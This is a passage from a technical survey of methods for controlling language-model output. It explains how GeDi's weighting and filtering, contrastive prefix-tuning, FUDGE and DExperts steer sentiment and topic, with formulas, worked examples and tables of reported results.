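It therefore matters whether prompt tokens count towards $t$, which the published description leaves unclear. The formula counts from the first token of the text, but the pseudocode starts from an empty text and has no rule for prompts. Zhong and colleagues, in their restatement of GeDi, multiply over only the generated tokens and leave out the root. If prompt tokens do count, the weighting is much weaker after a long prompt than after two words like "The painting", so results from one kind of prompt may not hold for the other.

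### The filter

GeDi also deletes candidate words. It ranks all words by class probability and keeps the top-ranked ones until their total steered probability is at least $1 - \rho$. It then sets the probability of every other word to zero. A larger $\rho$ deletes more words.

In an invented example, the steered probabilities after "The party was" are 35% for "amazing", 50% for "okay", 10% for "cinematic" and 5% for "awful". With $\rho = 0.7$, the words kept must total at least 30%. "Amazing" ranks first and reaches that alone, so the filter removes the rest, although greedy decoding without the filter would have chosen "okay". With $\rho = 0.1$, the filter removes only "awful".

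Krause and colleagues tested the two mechanisms separately on sentiment, with settings tuned to give similar perplexity. Weighting and filtering together produced the right sentiment in 96% of passages, according to a classifier. Filtering alone, with $\omega$ at zero, produced it in 95%. Weighting alone reached 86% and needed an exponent of 600. The filter accounted for nearly all of the effect in this test, which makes $\rho$ the more important strength setting. Length normalisation probably explains much of this. Taking a root brings the class probabilities closer together, which weakens the weighting, but it doesn't change their order, which the filter depends on. For toxicity, weighting alone was more effective than filtering alone.

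(The paper lists $\omega = 30$ for the sentiment experiments but 20 in this test. The scores for the combined version equal the average of the greedy results in the main experiment, so one of the two values is probably a misprint. At 30, the gain at position 40 would be 2.3-fold.)

The same test included an ordinary classifier small enough to score the whole vocabulary at every step, an LSTM (an older, lighter type of network) with 600 hidden units. Generation was still slightly slower than with GeDi and used more memory. With this classifier, GPT-2 XL produced the right sentiment in 73% of passages, and perplexity rose from 13.5 to 16.6. Reweighting the next word evidently works much better with a good classifier than with a weak one.

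### Two versions of the method

The name GeDi refers to two training procedures. The version published in 2021 trains the class-conditional model with the ordinary language-model loss, so the model learns only to predict the next word given the code. A model can do this well and still classify poorly, because most words are about equally likely in positive and negative reviews.

In the 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues addressed this by training the model to classify as well:

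$$L = \lambda L_g + (1 - \lambda) L_d$$

Here $L_g$ is the ordinary loss and $L_d$ is a discriminative loss, the average of $-\log p_\theta(c \mid x)$ over the training texts with their correct labels. At $\lambda = 1$ only the ordinary loss remains. Lower values give more weight to telling the classes apart and less to predicting text. The preprint also replaced the exponent $1/t$ with $\alpha/t$, where the scale $\alpha$ is learned in training and could offset part of the shrinkage described above. Its filter also kept any word with a class probability above a threshold $\tau$.

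The discriminative loss clearly helped in the preprint's topic experiments, where 74% of texts were on topic at $\lambda = 0.8$, compared with 61% at $\lambda = 1$. But the published models, trained without it, average 75% on the topics in their training data. This suggests the loss is not essential, although the two versions also differ in other settings. Comparing "GeDi" results across later papers requires knowing which version produced them.

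### Sentiment on the openings of books

The main sentiment experiment in the published paper tests whether a model trained on film reviews can steer fiction. Krause and colleagues took 50 prompts, each at least 150 characters long, from the beginnings of book chapters and had 14 systems continue them. The base model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Some systems decoded greedily with a repetition penalty. Others used top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 90%.

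Crowd workers rated each passage from 1 to 5 for positivity, fluency and resemblance to a book, with three ratings per passage. A RoBERTa classifier trained on a different set of film reviews measured label fidelity. Each cell in the table gives the result for positive steering, then for negative steering.

| System | Positivity (human) | Fluency (human) | Label fidelity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
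| GeDi, greedy | 3.73 / 2.15 | 4.43 / 4.06 | 96% / 96% | 12.8 / 14.2 |
| GeDi, top-p | 3.82 / 2.04 | 4.35 / 3.88 | 100% / 98% | 17.3 / 26.7 |
| PPLM, greedy | 3.70 / 2.57 | 4.37 / 4.21 | 76% / 78% | 14.0 / 15.8 |
| PPLM, top-p | 3.47 / 2.56 | 4.00 / 4.03 | 66% / 62% | 21.4 / 32.3 |
| Class-conditional model alone, greedy | 3.13 / 2.30 | 3.83 / 3.68 | 62% / 76% | 14.7 / 14.3 |
| CTRL, greedy | 2.85 / 2.87 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 48% / 48% | 9.7 / 9.7 |

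Without steering, GPT-2 XL scored 3.16 for positivity and 4.35 for fluency with greedy decoding, and 2.89 and 4.16 with top-p sampling.

GeDi controlled sentiment better than PPLM in three of the four comparisons. The exception is positive steering with greedy decoding, where the human ratings were practically identical (p = 0.99) even though GeDi's label fidelity, measured by a classifier, was 20 points higher. The two measures can differ because label fidelity counts how many passages the classifier labels with the intended sentiment, while the human rating averages how positive the passages are, so a few very positive passages can offset several neutral ones.

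The difference in positivity was significant in the other three comparisons. The p-values in the appendix are 0.01 for positive steering with top-p sampling, 0.005 for negative steering with greedy decoding and 0.0005 (0.005 in the main text) for negative steering with top-p sampling. Fluency differed significantly between the two methods only in positive steering with top-p sampling, where GeDi was more fluent. GeDi was also more than 30 times faster.

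Krause and colleagues tried to test PPLM fairly. They used five step sizes for the larger base model, and they trained PPLM's classifier on SST-5, as its inventors had, after getting weaker results with IMDb. But they don't mention ranking several passages per prompt, the step that had nearly doubled PPLM's sentiment score in its own evaluation. The experiment therefore compares GeDi with only the gradient-based part of PPLM.

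GeDi's results weaken the PPLM paper's case for shifting activations rather than reweighting the output. GeDi reweights the output and matches or beats PPLM's gradient updates, so the weighted-decoding baseline in the PPLM paper probably failed because of its classifier.

With greedy decoding, steering GeDi towards a negative target significantly reduced fluency, from 4.35 for unsteered GPT-2 XL to 4.06, while steering towards a positive target had no measurable effect. Perplexity predicted readers' fluency ratings poorly. CTRL had the lowest perplexity in the table, 9.7, but when the target was positive, readers found it less fluent than GeDi with greedy decoding.

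When the class-conditional model generates text on its own, it often writes film reviews, a problem that the contrast between codes is meant to solve. Annotators thought that 61% of its passages resembled film reviews and 27% of CTRL's resembled Amazon reviews, compared with less than 5% for every other system. Given a prompt in which a woman named Tracy thanks her visitors for coming in and pulls up a chair, the class-conditional model under the positive code wrote a film review praising Jennifer Aniston's acting. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, the scene led into a warm account of work with girls at a school. On a five-point scale for resemblance to a book, GeDi with greedy decoding scored 4.18 for positive steering and 4.21 for negative, and the class-conditional model scored 3.18 and 2.70.

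Some of that improvement must come from using a different model to generate the text, since GPT-2 XL is over four times as large and had no extra training on reviews. Separating the two effects would require guiding GPT-2 XL with the positive code alone, which none of the 14 systems did.

Later tests were less favourable. Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and sampled from the 200 most likely tokens. GeDi produced the right sentiment 94% of the time, but its text had a perplexity of 170, against 35 for PPLM. Human judges rated its fluency 2.60 out of 5. Qian and colleagues also found high perplexity in their 2022 comparison. In Lorandi and Belz's re-run, GeDi was nearly perfect on negative sentiment but weaker on positive.

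### Topics, including ones absent from training

Topics such as "sports" have no natural opposite, as positive sentiment does, so Krause and colleagues label topics as true or false for a given text. Half of the training examples begin with "true" and the text's own topic, and the other half with "false" and a topic chosen at random. An article about dinosaurs might follow "true science" in one example and "false business" in another. To write about science, GeDi compares the model's predictions after "true science" with those after "false science".

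The topic is an ordinary word in the input, so a user can try *zero-shot* control by entering a word that was not a label in training. The class-conditional model started out as GPT-2 and already has a representation of words like "space" or "fire", so it may be able to detect whether a text fits them.

To test it, Krause and colleagues trained four class-conditional models on news articles, each on three of the collection's four topics. They then used these models to steer GPT-2 XL from short news prompts, with an exponent of 150, five times the listed value for sentiment. A classifier trained on all four topics labelled the generated text.

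| Topic | Unsteered GPT-2 XL | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic held out | Class-conditional model alone, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% | 28% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% | 12% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% | 50% |

Zero-shot control clearly worked for sports: the share of text the classifier assigned to that topic rose from 6% to 62%. Science scored highest, but the classifier already assigned 68% of the unsteered text to it, so steering added only 16 points. Business reached only 36%, though it started at 4%, and it was also the hardest topic when the model had trained on it.

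Steering largely fails for World, at 30% against 22% without steering. The label may be the cause, because "world" means international news in this collection, and a model that has not seen the category has little reason to read the word that way. Zero-shot control depends on the ordinary meaning of the topic's name matching what the user intends.

More concrete topic names gave convincing samples. A model trained on science, sports and business continued the prompt "In a shocking finding" with a mysterious object near Proxima Centauri when the topic was space, and with an arson plot against fire crews when it was fire. For history, it described newly discovered documents proving that Richard II was descended from Henry VIII, which is impossible because Henry was born almost a century after Richard died. The class probability measures only whether the passage is on topic.

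## Contrastive prefixes: learned vectors trained against each other

GeDi compares two class-conditional predictions for every word it generates. Qian and colleagues made this comparison during training instead. They trained one prefix per attribute for a frozen GPT-2 and penalised each prefix when it made texts with the other attributes likely. To generate text, a user puts the chosen prefix in front of the prompt and runs GPT-2 as usual. The method builds on prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang developed for tasks such as turning tables into sentences.

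### Prefix-tuning

Prefix-tuning builds on the observation that the right context can steer a language model without any change to its weights. For example, a model gives "Obama" a much higher probability after "Barack". Gradient descent can't be applied to words, so Li and Liang optimised the activations directly.

Normally the model computes the activations $h_i$ at position $i$ from the token there, $z_i$, and the activations before it. At the prefix positions it reads them from a learned table $P_\theta$:

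$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix} \\ \mathrm{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the medium-sized GPT-2, each row of the table holds a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value for each of 24 layers, or 49,152 numbers in total. Qian and colleagues used ten-position prefixes, so each prefix has 491,520 numbers, about 0.14% of the model's size.

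A design with fewer learned parameters would train only the input embeddings at the prefix positions and let the network compute the activations in higher layers. Li and Liang tested this on a dataset of restaurant descriptions. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written references, fell from 69.7 with a full prefix to 62.2 with ten learned embeddings and 48.1 with one. A learned embedding affects the upper layers only through the layers below, while a full prefix supplies keys and values directly to every layer.

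During training, the program runs the frozen model on a text with the prefix in front and measures how well the model predicts each word. A backward pass carries the gradient through all the layers to the prefix, and the program adjusts only the prefix. Unlike PPLM, prefix-tuning needs no backward passes after training.

Adjusting the table directly turned out to be unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller table, with 512 numbers per position, together with a network that expands each row to full size. Qian and colleagues do the expansion with a matrix:

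$$H_\theta[i,j] = W_i\, H'_\theta[i,j]$$

Here $H_\theta[i,j]$ is the full set of activations at position $j$ of prefix $i$, $H'_\theta[i,j]$ is the smaller version and $W_i$ is the matrix. The matrix adds parameters during training, since turning 512 numbers into 49,152 takes 25 million entries, about 50 times as many as a ten-position prefix has. Once training ends, the program stores the expanded prefix and discards the matrix and the smaller version. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that training through the smaller version helps because the keys and values at a position come from the same small row and so share a structure, which reduces the number of examples needed to estimate them.

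Lengthening the prefix helped up to ten positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling but test results got slightly worse, a sign of overfitting. With little training data, starting the prefix from the activations of real words, even irrelevant ones like "elephant", worked much better than starting from random numbers.

### Adding a loss that separates the prefixes

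Ordinary prefix-tuning would train a positive prefix on favourable reviews and, separately, a negative prefix on unfavourable ones. Qian and colleagues train all the prefixes for one *aspect*, such as sentiment or topic, at the same time. For a text $x$ with label $y$, they minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{sup}} = \omega_1 L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \omega_2 L_d$$

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y) \qquad L_d = -\log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')}$$

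where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives the text when prefix $y$ comes first. The first part is the ordinary prefix-tuning loss. The second part falls when the right prefix makes the text more likely or the other prefixes make it less likely. The weights were 0.8 and 0.2.

In an invented example, a favourable review has a probability of $2 \times 10^{-50}$ with the positive prefix and $1 \times 10^{-50}$ with the negative one. The fraction in $L_d$ is then 2/3, which makes $L_d$ 0.41. If training doubles both probabilities, $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ falls but $L_d$ stays the same. If instead only the probability with the negative prefix changes, falling to a tenth, $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ stays the same but $L_d$ falls to 0.05. $L_d$ therefore uses favourable reviews to train the negative prefix as well.

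The loss has the same form as Krause and colleagues' combined loss in the GeDi preprint. The main difference is that Qian and colleagues do not normalise by length, so a long review is soon classified as positive or negative with near certainty, and the gradient of $L_d$ nearly vanishes once that classification is right. The contrast probably affects training mainly through short or ambiguous texts.

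GPT-2 generates with only one prefix in place, so features shared by all the training texts don't cancel out as they do in GeDi. Film vocabulary, for example, is about as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones, so $L_d$ doesn't remove it, and $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ makes it more likely.

### What the extra loss contributes

Removing $L_d$ leaves ordinary prefix-tuning, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of $L_d$. Qian and colleagues trained sentiment prefixes on 11,250 IMDb film reviews and topic prefixes on AG News (four topics) and DBpedia (14 topics). They generated 45 completions for each of 15 sentiment prompts and 20 topic prompts, and used RoBERTa classifiers to score attribute relevance.

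| Attribute | Plain GPT-2 | Ordinary prefixes | Contrastive prefixes | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8% | 65.1% | 79.9% | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2% | 75.5% | 83.3% | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| AG News topics | 25.0% | 85.5% | 91.6% | 24.3 | 22.7 |
| DBpedia topics | 7.2% | 56.5% | 90.3% | 25.2 | 35.4 |

The gain is largest for DBpedia, where each prefix has to distinguish its topic from 13 others. DBpedia is also the only case in the table where perplexity clearly rose. For sentiment, relevance rose by 8 to 15 points with almost no increase in perplexity. The extra loss also made a large difference to toxicity.

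The topic scores call for some caution because each topic classifier was trained on one half of a dataset and the prefixes on the other half. Text that merely resembles the dataset may be easier for such a classifier to label. Qian and colleagues also used a single random seed throughout, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* and found smaller gains. They used the same size of GPT-2 but different prompts and a different sentiment classifier. Contrastive training raised sentiment relevance from 71.9% to 78.7%, but raised relevance on the four AG News topics only from 84.8% to 85.8%.

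Ma and colleagues also measured how much of the training domain leaks into the output. Their topic classifier labelled up to 98% of IMDb reviews as science and technology, presumably because none of its news categories fits films. They used that label as a marker of film-review text and measured how far the share of outputs with that label was from 50%. The difference was 27.5 points for plain GPT-2, 40.6 for ordinary prefixes and 39.9 for contrastive ones. Training the prefixes against each other therefore barely reduced the leakage, as the form of the loss would suggest.

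The samples show the same problem. Given the prompt "The last time" and a positive target, a contrastive prefix produced a sentence about seeing a film and not liking it. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the prompt "The book" with a negative target led to a disappointed comment about a film of *The Hobbit*. Not every prompt led to text about films, however. "The potato" with a positive target led to praise for potato chips as a family meal.

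### Training with 24 examples

Qian and colleagues repeated the training with 1,000 and with 24 labelled texts per attribute. Each cell gives relevance, then perplexity.

| Texts per attribute | Negative | Positive | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 66.9% / 21.1 | 81.3% / 19.4 | 81.5% / 56.3 | 80.6% / 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 74.1% / 14.6 | 79.3% / 15.5 | 89.5% / 24.3 | 89.3% / 36.2 |
| Full data | 79.9% / 14.3 | 83.3% / 14.0 | 91.6% / 22.7 | 90.3% / 35.4 |

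Training on a thousand examples works nearly as well as training on the full data, except on negative sentiment. With only 24 examples, relevance stays surprisingly high. On DBpedia, contrastive prefixes reach 80.6%, far above the 56.5% that ordinary prefixes reach with all the data. But perplexity rises, and on AG News it is two and a half times as high as with the full data. Overfitting is a likely cause, since training fits almost half a million parameters to 24 texts.

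These figures come from one sample of 24 texts per attribute. In their own small-data tests, Li and Liang drew five different samples at each size and trained twice on each. Without such repeats, it is hard to tell how much the figures depend on the choice of 24 texts.

### Training without labels

The unsupervised version assumes two attributes but has no labels to show which text has which. It works as follows.

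1. An encoder, made from a pretrained GPT-2 and one extra layer, turns the training text into a vector.
2. The program measures the distance from this vector to each prefix. The closer a prefix is, the more likely it is to be chosen.
3. The Gumbel-Softmax trick makes the choice. It adds random noise to the scores and replaces an all-or-nothing selection with a weighted blend that leans towards one prefix. The blend changes smoothly, so a gradient can pass through it to the encoder.
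4. GPT-2 tries to reproduce the text with the selected prefix in front. The program hides half of the input tokens at random, which forces the prefix to carry more of the information.

The loss has three parts, $L_{\mathrm{uns}} = \omega_1 L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \omega_2 L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \omega_3 L_c$. The first measures how well GPT-2 reproduces the text, and the second discourages the encoder from straying too far from even odds. The third is a contrastive loss with a margin $m$:

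$$L_c = \max\left(m - \lVert p(z \mid x) - p(\bar z \mid x) \rVert_2,\; 0\right)^2$$

Here $z$ is the selected prefix and $\bar z$ is the opposite one. Both probabilities come from Bayes' rule, as in the supervised loss. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities differ by at least $m$.

The method steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment but not towards negative. Positive relevance reached 77.6%, but negative relevance was 40.7%, below the 43.8% of plain GPT-2. The classifier had to choose between positive and negative, so it labelled 59.3% of the texts written with the negative prefix as positive, a larger share than for plain GPT-2.

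The ablation suggests that the margin loss did not help separate the sentiments. The two prefixes produced positive text 77.6% and 59.3% of the time with it, a gap of 18 points, and 64.1% and 45.1% of the time without it, a gap of 19. Qian and colleagues think the encoder may have sorted the reviews by something other than sentiment, which is subtler than the difference between toxic and ordinary comments, where the method did better. The loss doesn't define the attribute, so a person has to read the output to find out which prefix is which. Putting the sentence "This is a negative review:" before the prompt also needs no labels, and it reached 71.6%.

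### Sentiment and topic together

Controlling two aspects at once is difficult because few datasets have labels for both. Amazon reviews are labeled only for sentiment, and DBpedia entries only for topic. Qian and colleagues tried two solutions.

The simple solution to controlling both sentiment and topic is to train their prefixes separately and place one after the other, giving a prefix of 20 positions. Their order made no difference. The semi-supervised solution trains ten-position prefixes for both aspects together. An encoder like the one in the unsupervised method learns from the label that is present and predicts the missing one. The encoder is trained alone for 80,000 steps, then together with the prefixes for another 80,000.

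| Method | Negative target: sentiment / topic | Perplexity | Positive target: sentiment / topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 58.5% / 7.2% | 14.1 | 41.5% / 7.2% | 14.1 |
| Concatenated prefixes | 66.0% / 64.9% | 18.2 | 81.8% / 71.2% | 16.8 |
| Semi-supervised prefixes | 81.2% / 76.9% | 41.3 | 88.9% / 73.1% | 38.5 |
| Semi-supervised, without $L_d$ | 61.0% / 38.1% | 33.8 | 81.0% / 45.3% | 28.1 |

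Joint training improves every relevance score but more than doubles perplexity. Qian and colleagues consider this loss of quality acceptable. For the positive target, however, the loss is large relative to the gains, since topic relevance rises by only two points and sentiment relevance by seven.

The separate scores don't show how many texts satisfy both requirements. For concatenated prefixes with a negative target, 66.0% of texts have the right sentiment and 64.9% the right topic. The share with both could be between 31% and 65%, depending on how many texts fail both. With joint training, the range is 58% to 77%.

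Concatenation is practical because a new aspect needs only its own prefixes. Contrastive training reduces this flexibility within an aspect, because the existing topic prefixes were never trained against a fifteenth topic. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) describes another way to combine prefixes, using one for the whole task alongside others selected by each input's attributes.

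### Adjusting the strength afterwards

A trained prefix has no equivalent of PPLM's step size or GeDi's exponent. The weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ balance the two losses, but changing them requires retraining. *LiFi* (2024), which presents another control method, describes prefix methods as efficient but lacking in control strength.

Ma and colleagues supply a setting by adding a second prefix. They train a *specific* prefix on texts with the attribute and a *general* prefix on the whole dataset, then combine the scores (logits) that GPT-2 gives each word under the two:

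$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\, z_t^{\text{specific}} - (\alpha - 1)\, z_t^{\text{general}}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula uses only the specific prefix. Larger values amplify its differences from the general one. Suppose "film" has a probability of 0.2 with either prefix but 0.01 in plain GPT-2. At $\alpha = 2$ the formula gives $0.2^2/0.2 = 0.2$, so the film vocabulary gets no boost. Using plain GPT-2 in place of the general prefix would give $0.2^2/0.01 = 4$ before rescaling, a 20-fold increase.

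In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the general prefix raised sentiment relevance from 71.9% to 80.3% for ordinary prefixes and from 78.7% to 89.0% for contrastive ones, with slightly lower perplexity in both cases. Replacing it with plain GPT-2 lowered the result for ordinary prefixes to 67.9%. Some film language remained. The second pass in effect restored the comparison at generation time that contrastive training had removed, and it raised the time per sample from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

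*LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength of a prefix without a second pass, though it was developed to counter the weakening of prefixes as texts grow longer. If every position receives the same attention on average, a prefix of length $l_{\mathrm{pre}}$ in a sequence of length $l$ gets a share of $l_{\mathrm{pre}}/l$. A prefix of ten positions would get 17% in a sequence of 60 and 1.9% in one of 520. Real attention is less even, but the prefix's measured share declined along a similar curve.

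Yang and colleagues add $\alpha \log(l/l_{\mathrm{pre}})$ to the prefix's attention scores before the softmax. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same simplifying assumption, the shares in the example become 33% and 12%. A higher $\alpha$ gives the prefix more influence, so a user can adjust the prefix's strength after training. Yang and colleagues report better control for six prefix-based methods and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

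Control can weaken over the course of a long text. In 512-token texts generated with Air-Decoding, the prefix-based method of Zhong and colleagues, sentiment relevance fell from 92.5% in the first half to 74.9% in the second. Contrastive prefixes also lost control as texts got longer. Qian and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens, so they tested prefixes under favourable conditions.

### What a prefix can make a frozen model do

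Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix changes inside one attention layer. If $t_i$ is the layer's original output at position $i$, a prefix of one position turns it into

$$t_i' = a_i\, W_V s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i$$

where $W_V s$ is the value vector at the prefix position and $a_i$ is the share of attention that the prefix takes. The prefix adds a fixed vector and scales down everything else. It can't change how the remaining attention is divided among the words of the prompt, although it can do so indirectly in later layers.

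Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. One model had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix scored 0%. When the original training covered four tasks, including both orders, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine known skills, such as sorting and then adding one (93%), but could not teach a model to count repeated digits (1%). In a smaller model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while LoRA, which trains compact additions to the weights, reached 92% with the same number of trained parameters.

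Sentiment and topic control resemble the task-selection experiment. GPT-2 can already write complaints and sports reports, so the prefix only has to select one.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, where they treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor and the prefix as evidence about what it is predicting. They trained small networks on sequences of flips from coins of every possible bias. A prefix of six learned vectors then made a network predict flips of a coin with a bias of 0.2 optimally, which no sequence of six flips could do. But prefixes could not adapt the network optimally to a source that used a 0.2 coin half the time and a 0.8 coin the other half, because evidence about a coin narrows the plausible biases around one value and cannot leave two separate values. Adjusting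 the weights can overcome this limit.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, that the number of input-output pairs a transformer can memorise through a learned prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. There is also an upper bound on this number, however long the prompt is. These limits matter more for teaching a model facts than for setting its tone.

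Prefix-tuning has done badly in some tests on newer models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on classification, training with one example per class. On BigBench, a set of varied language tasks, prefix-tuning scored 21.3% and LoRA scored 67.4% with LLaMA2-7B-Chat. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the scores were 52.0% and 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues dispute that fixed attention patterns are to blame, because the results were poor even though prefixes changed these deeper models' patterns considerably. They attribute the problem to the share $a_i$ in the equation above. When it is large, the input has little influence, and when it is small, the prefix has little effect. Moving the learned component outside the attention calculation raised the BigBench scores to 71.2% and 76.6%. The tests involved choosing labels rather than writing in a given tone, so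 they are only indirect evidence about contrastive prefixes.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), which trains vectors to add to a model's activations, omits prefix-tuning from its baselines, partly because prefix-tuning suppresses the original activations, which may make the model less useful. But learned prefixes can have effects that are hard to get with words. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), they shifted a frozen model's answers to questions about syllogisms, and the effect carried over to other cases. Short, logically irrelevant phrases sometimes changed individual answers, but their effect did not carry over in the same way.

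## FUDGE, DExperts and later ways of guiding the next word

Other groups kept GeDi's idea of a separate guide during generation and looked for better guides. Their methods share a form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{score}(x_t) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + w\, r(x_{\le t})$$

The base model supplies the first term, and the guide supplies $r$, a rating of the text up to and including the candidate word. The control strength is $w$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $r$ is the logarithm of the class probability and $w$ is $\omega$, this is GeDi's formula.

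The table compares GeDi with FUDGE, *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) and *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, or RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023). The methods differ in the guide, the rating, the strength of the guidance and the number of candidate words they consider.

| Method | Guide | Rating $r$ | Strength $w$ for sentiment | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | one language model with control codes | log of the class probability | 30 | whole vocabulary, then a filter |
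| FUDGE | classifier for unfinished texts | log of the predicted probability | always 1 (sentiment not tested) | 200 most likely |
| DExperts | two language models | log of the ratio of their probabilities | 3.2 | most likely words totalling 90% |
| RAD | reward model | reward between 0 and 1 | 10 to 60 | 20 or 50 most likely |

Guides can also assess properties other than tone. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, covers one that analyses program code as the model writes it and another that compares the text with an image.

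### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

The exact rule requires $p(a \mid x_{\le t})$, the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict this directly. They cut each training text after its first token, after its second and so on, and gave every piece the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to average over continuations during training. If 70% of the texts that begin "The film was never" are positive, its best prediction for that opening is 0.7.

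The average covers the continuations in the training data, so it suits the base model only if that model would continue the texts similarly. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein met this condition by training on ten million texts sampled from the base model, GPT-2 medium. PPLM, by contrast, scores a fragment that ends one token ahead. GeDi estimates the outcome indirectly, from two long products of word probabilities, and then distorts the estimate with a root and a large exponent.

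For topics, the classifier predicts whether a given word $w_j$ from a list of $N$ words will appear later in the text. FUDGE adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(w_j \mid x_{\le t})$$

to each candidate's log-probability. With $\lambda = 4$, this approximates a requirement that four randomly chosen words from the list appear. One sample about space mentions "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" is not on the list, but it makes "Earth", which is, more likely to follow.

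Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on the PPLM topic test. In paired comparisons, human judges found 74% of FUDGE's passages on topic and 45% of PPLM's, with fluency scores of 4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM. Yang and Klein ran PPLM without ranking its samples, and its 45% is close to the 46.9% that Dathathri and colleagues measured for gradients alone.

The comparison with simple weighted decoding is more informative about looking ahead, because both methods reweight the output using the same word lists. Weighted decoding, which added a fixed bonus to every listed word, scored 49% for topic and only 2.50 for fluency, since it often just repeated the list. FUDGE scored 75% and 4.21 in the same comparison.

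In a harder test, on poetry, the second line of a couplet had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE used a separate classifier for each requirement and added their log-probabilities, which assumes that the requirements are independent. It met all three 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for PPLM. Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last layer, which PPLM's classifiers use as input, does not represent metre and rhyme in an accessible form. FUDGE's classifiers use the text itself. FUDGE's output was less fluent than plain GPT-2's, with a perplexity of 71 compared with 44.

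FUDGE also made a Spanish–English translation model's output slightly more formal. The average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with no loss of accuracy, although many of the changes were only to punctuation and capital letters.

### DExperts: a ratio of two language models

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an *expert* on text with the attribute and an *anti-expert* on text with the opposite one. If $z_t$, $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next word comes from

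$$\tilde p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^+ - z_t^-)\big) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{p^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The example below uses "The party was" again. The expert and anti-expert have the same probabilities that GeDi's class-conditional model gave under its two codes, and the base model's probabilities are invented. Both strengths are 1, and "The party was" counts as neutral.

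| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | DExperts | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 20% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | 74% | 36% |
| okay | 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 25% | 60% |
| awful | 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1% | 4% |

At $\alpha = 3.2$, the value in the sentiment experiments, "amazing" would get 99.7%.

Both methods start from the same ratio. Let $o$ be the odds that the text, including the candidate word, belongs to the desired class:

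$$o = \frac{p(x_{\le t} \mid c)}{p(x_{\le t} \mid \bar c)} \qquad \text{DExperts: } o^{\alpha} \qquad \text{GeDi: } \left(\frac{o^{1/t}}{1 + o^{1/t}}\right)^{\omega}$$

DExperts multiplies each candidate's probability by a power of the odds. The earlier words contribute the same factor for every candidate, so only the new word's ratio matters. GeDi first turns the odds into a probability, which is nearly equal to the odds when they are small but can't exceed 1.

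This ceiling matters once the text is clearly positive. Without its root and exponent, GeDi favours "amazing" over "okay" by a factor of 8.3 when the earlier text has odds of 99 to 1 against being positive, 1.8 at even odds, and 1.1 at 9 to 1 in favour. In DExperts the factor is always 9.

Bayes' rule supports easing off in this way, since a text that is almost certain to end up positive needs no more steering. But GeDi's length correction also weakens the effect of each new word, so at position 40 with $\omega = 20$, "amazing" gains only 1.7-fold over a neutral word. With DExperts at $\alpha = 3.2$, the gain is about 1,100-fold at every position.

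Such a large factor could easily push out the ordinary words that a sentence needs. To limit this, Liu and colleagues first discard every word outside the smallest set that holds 90% of the base model's probability, so the experts can only reweight the words that remain.

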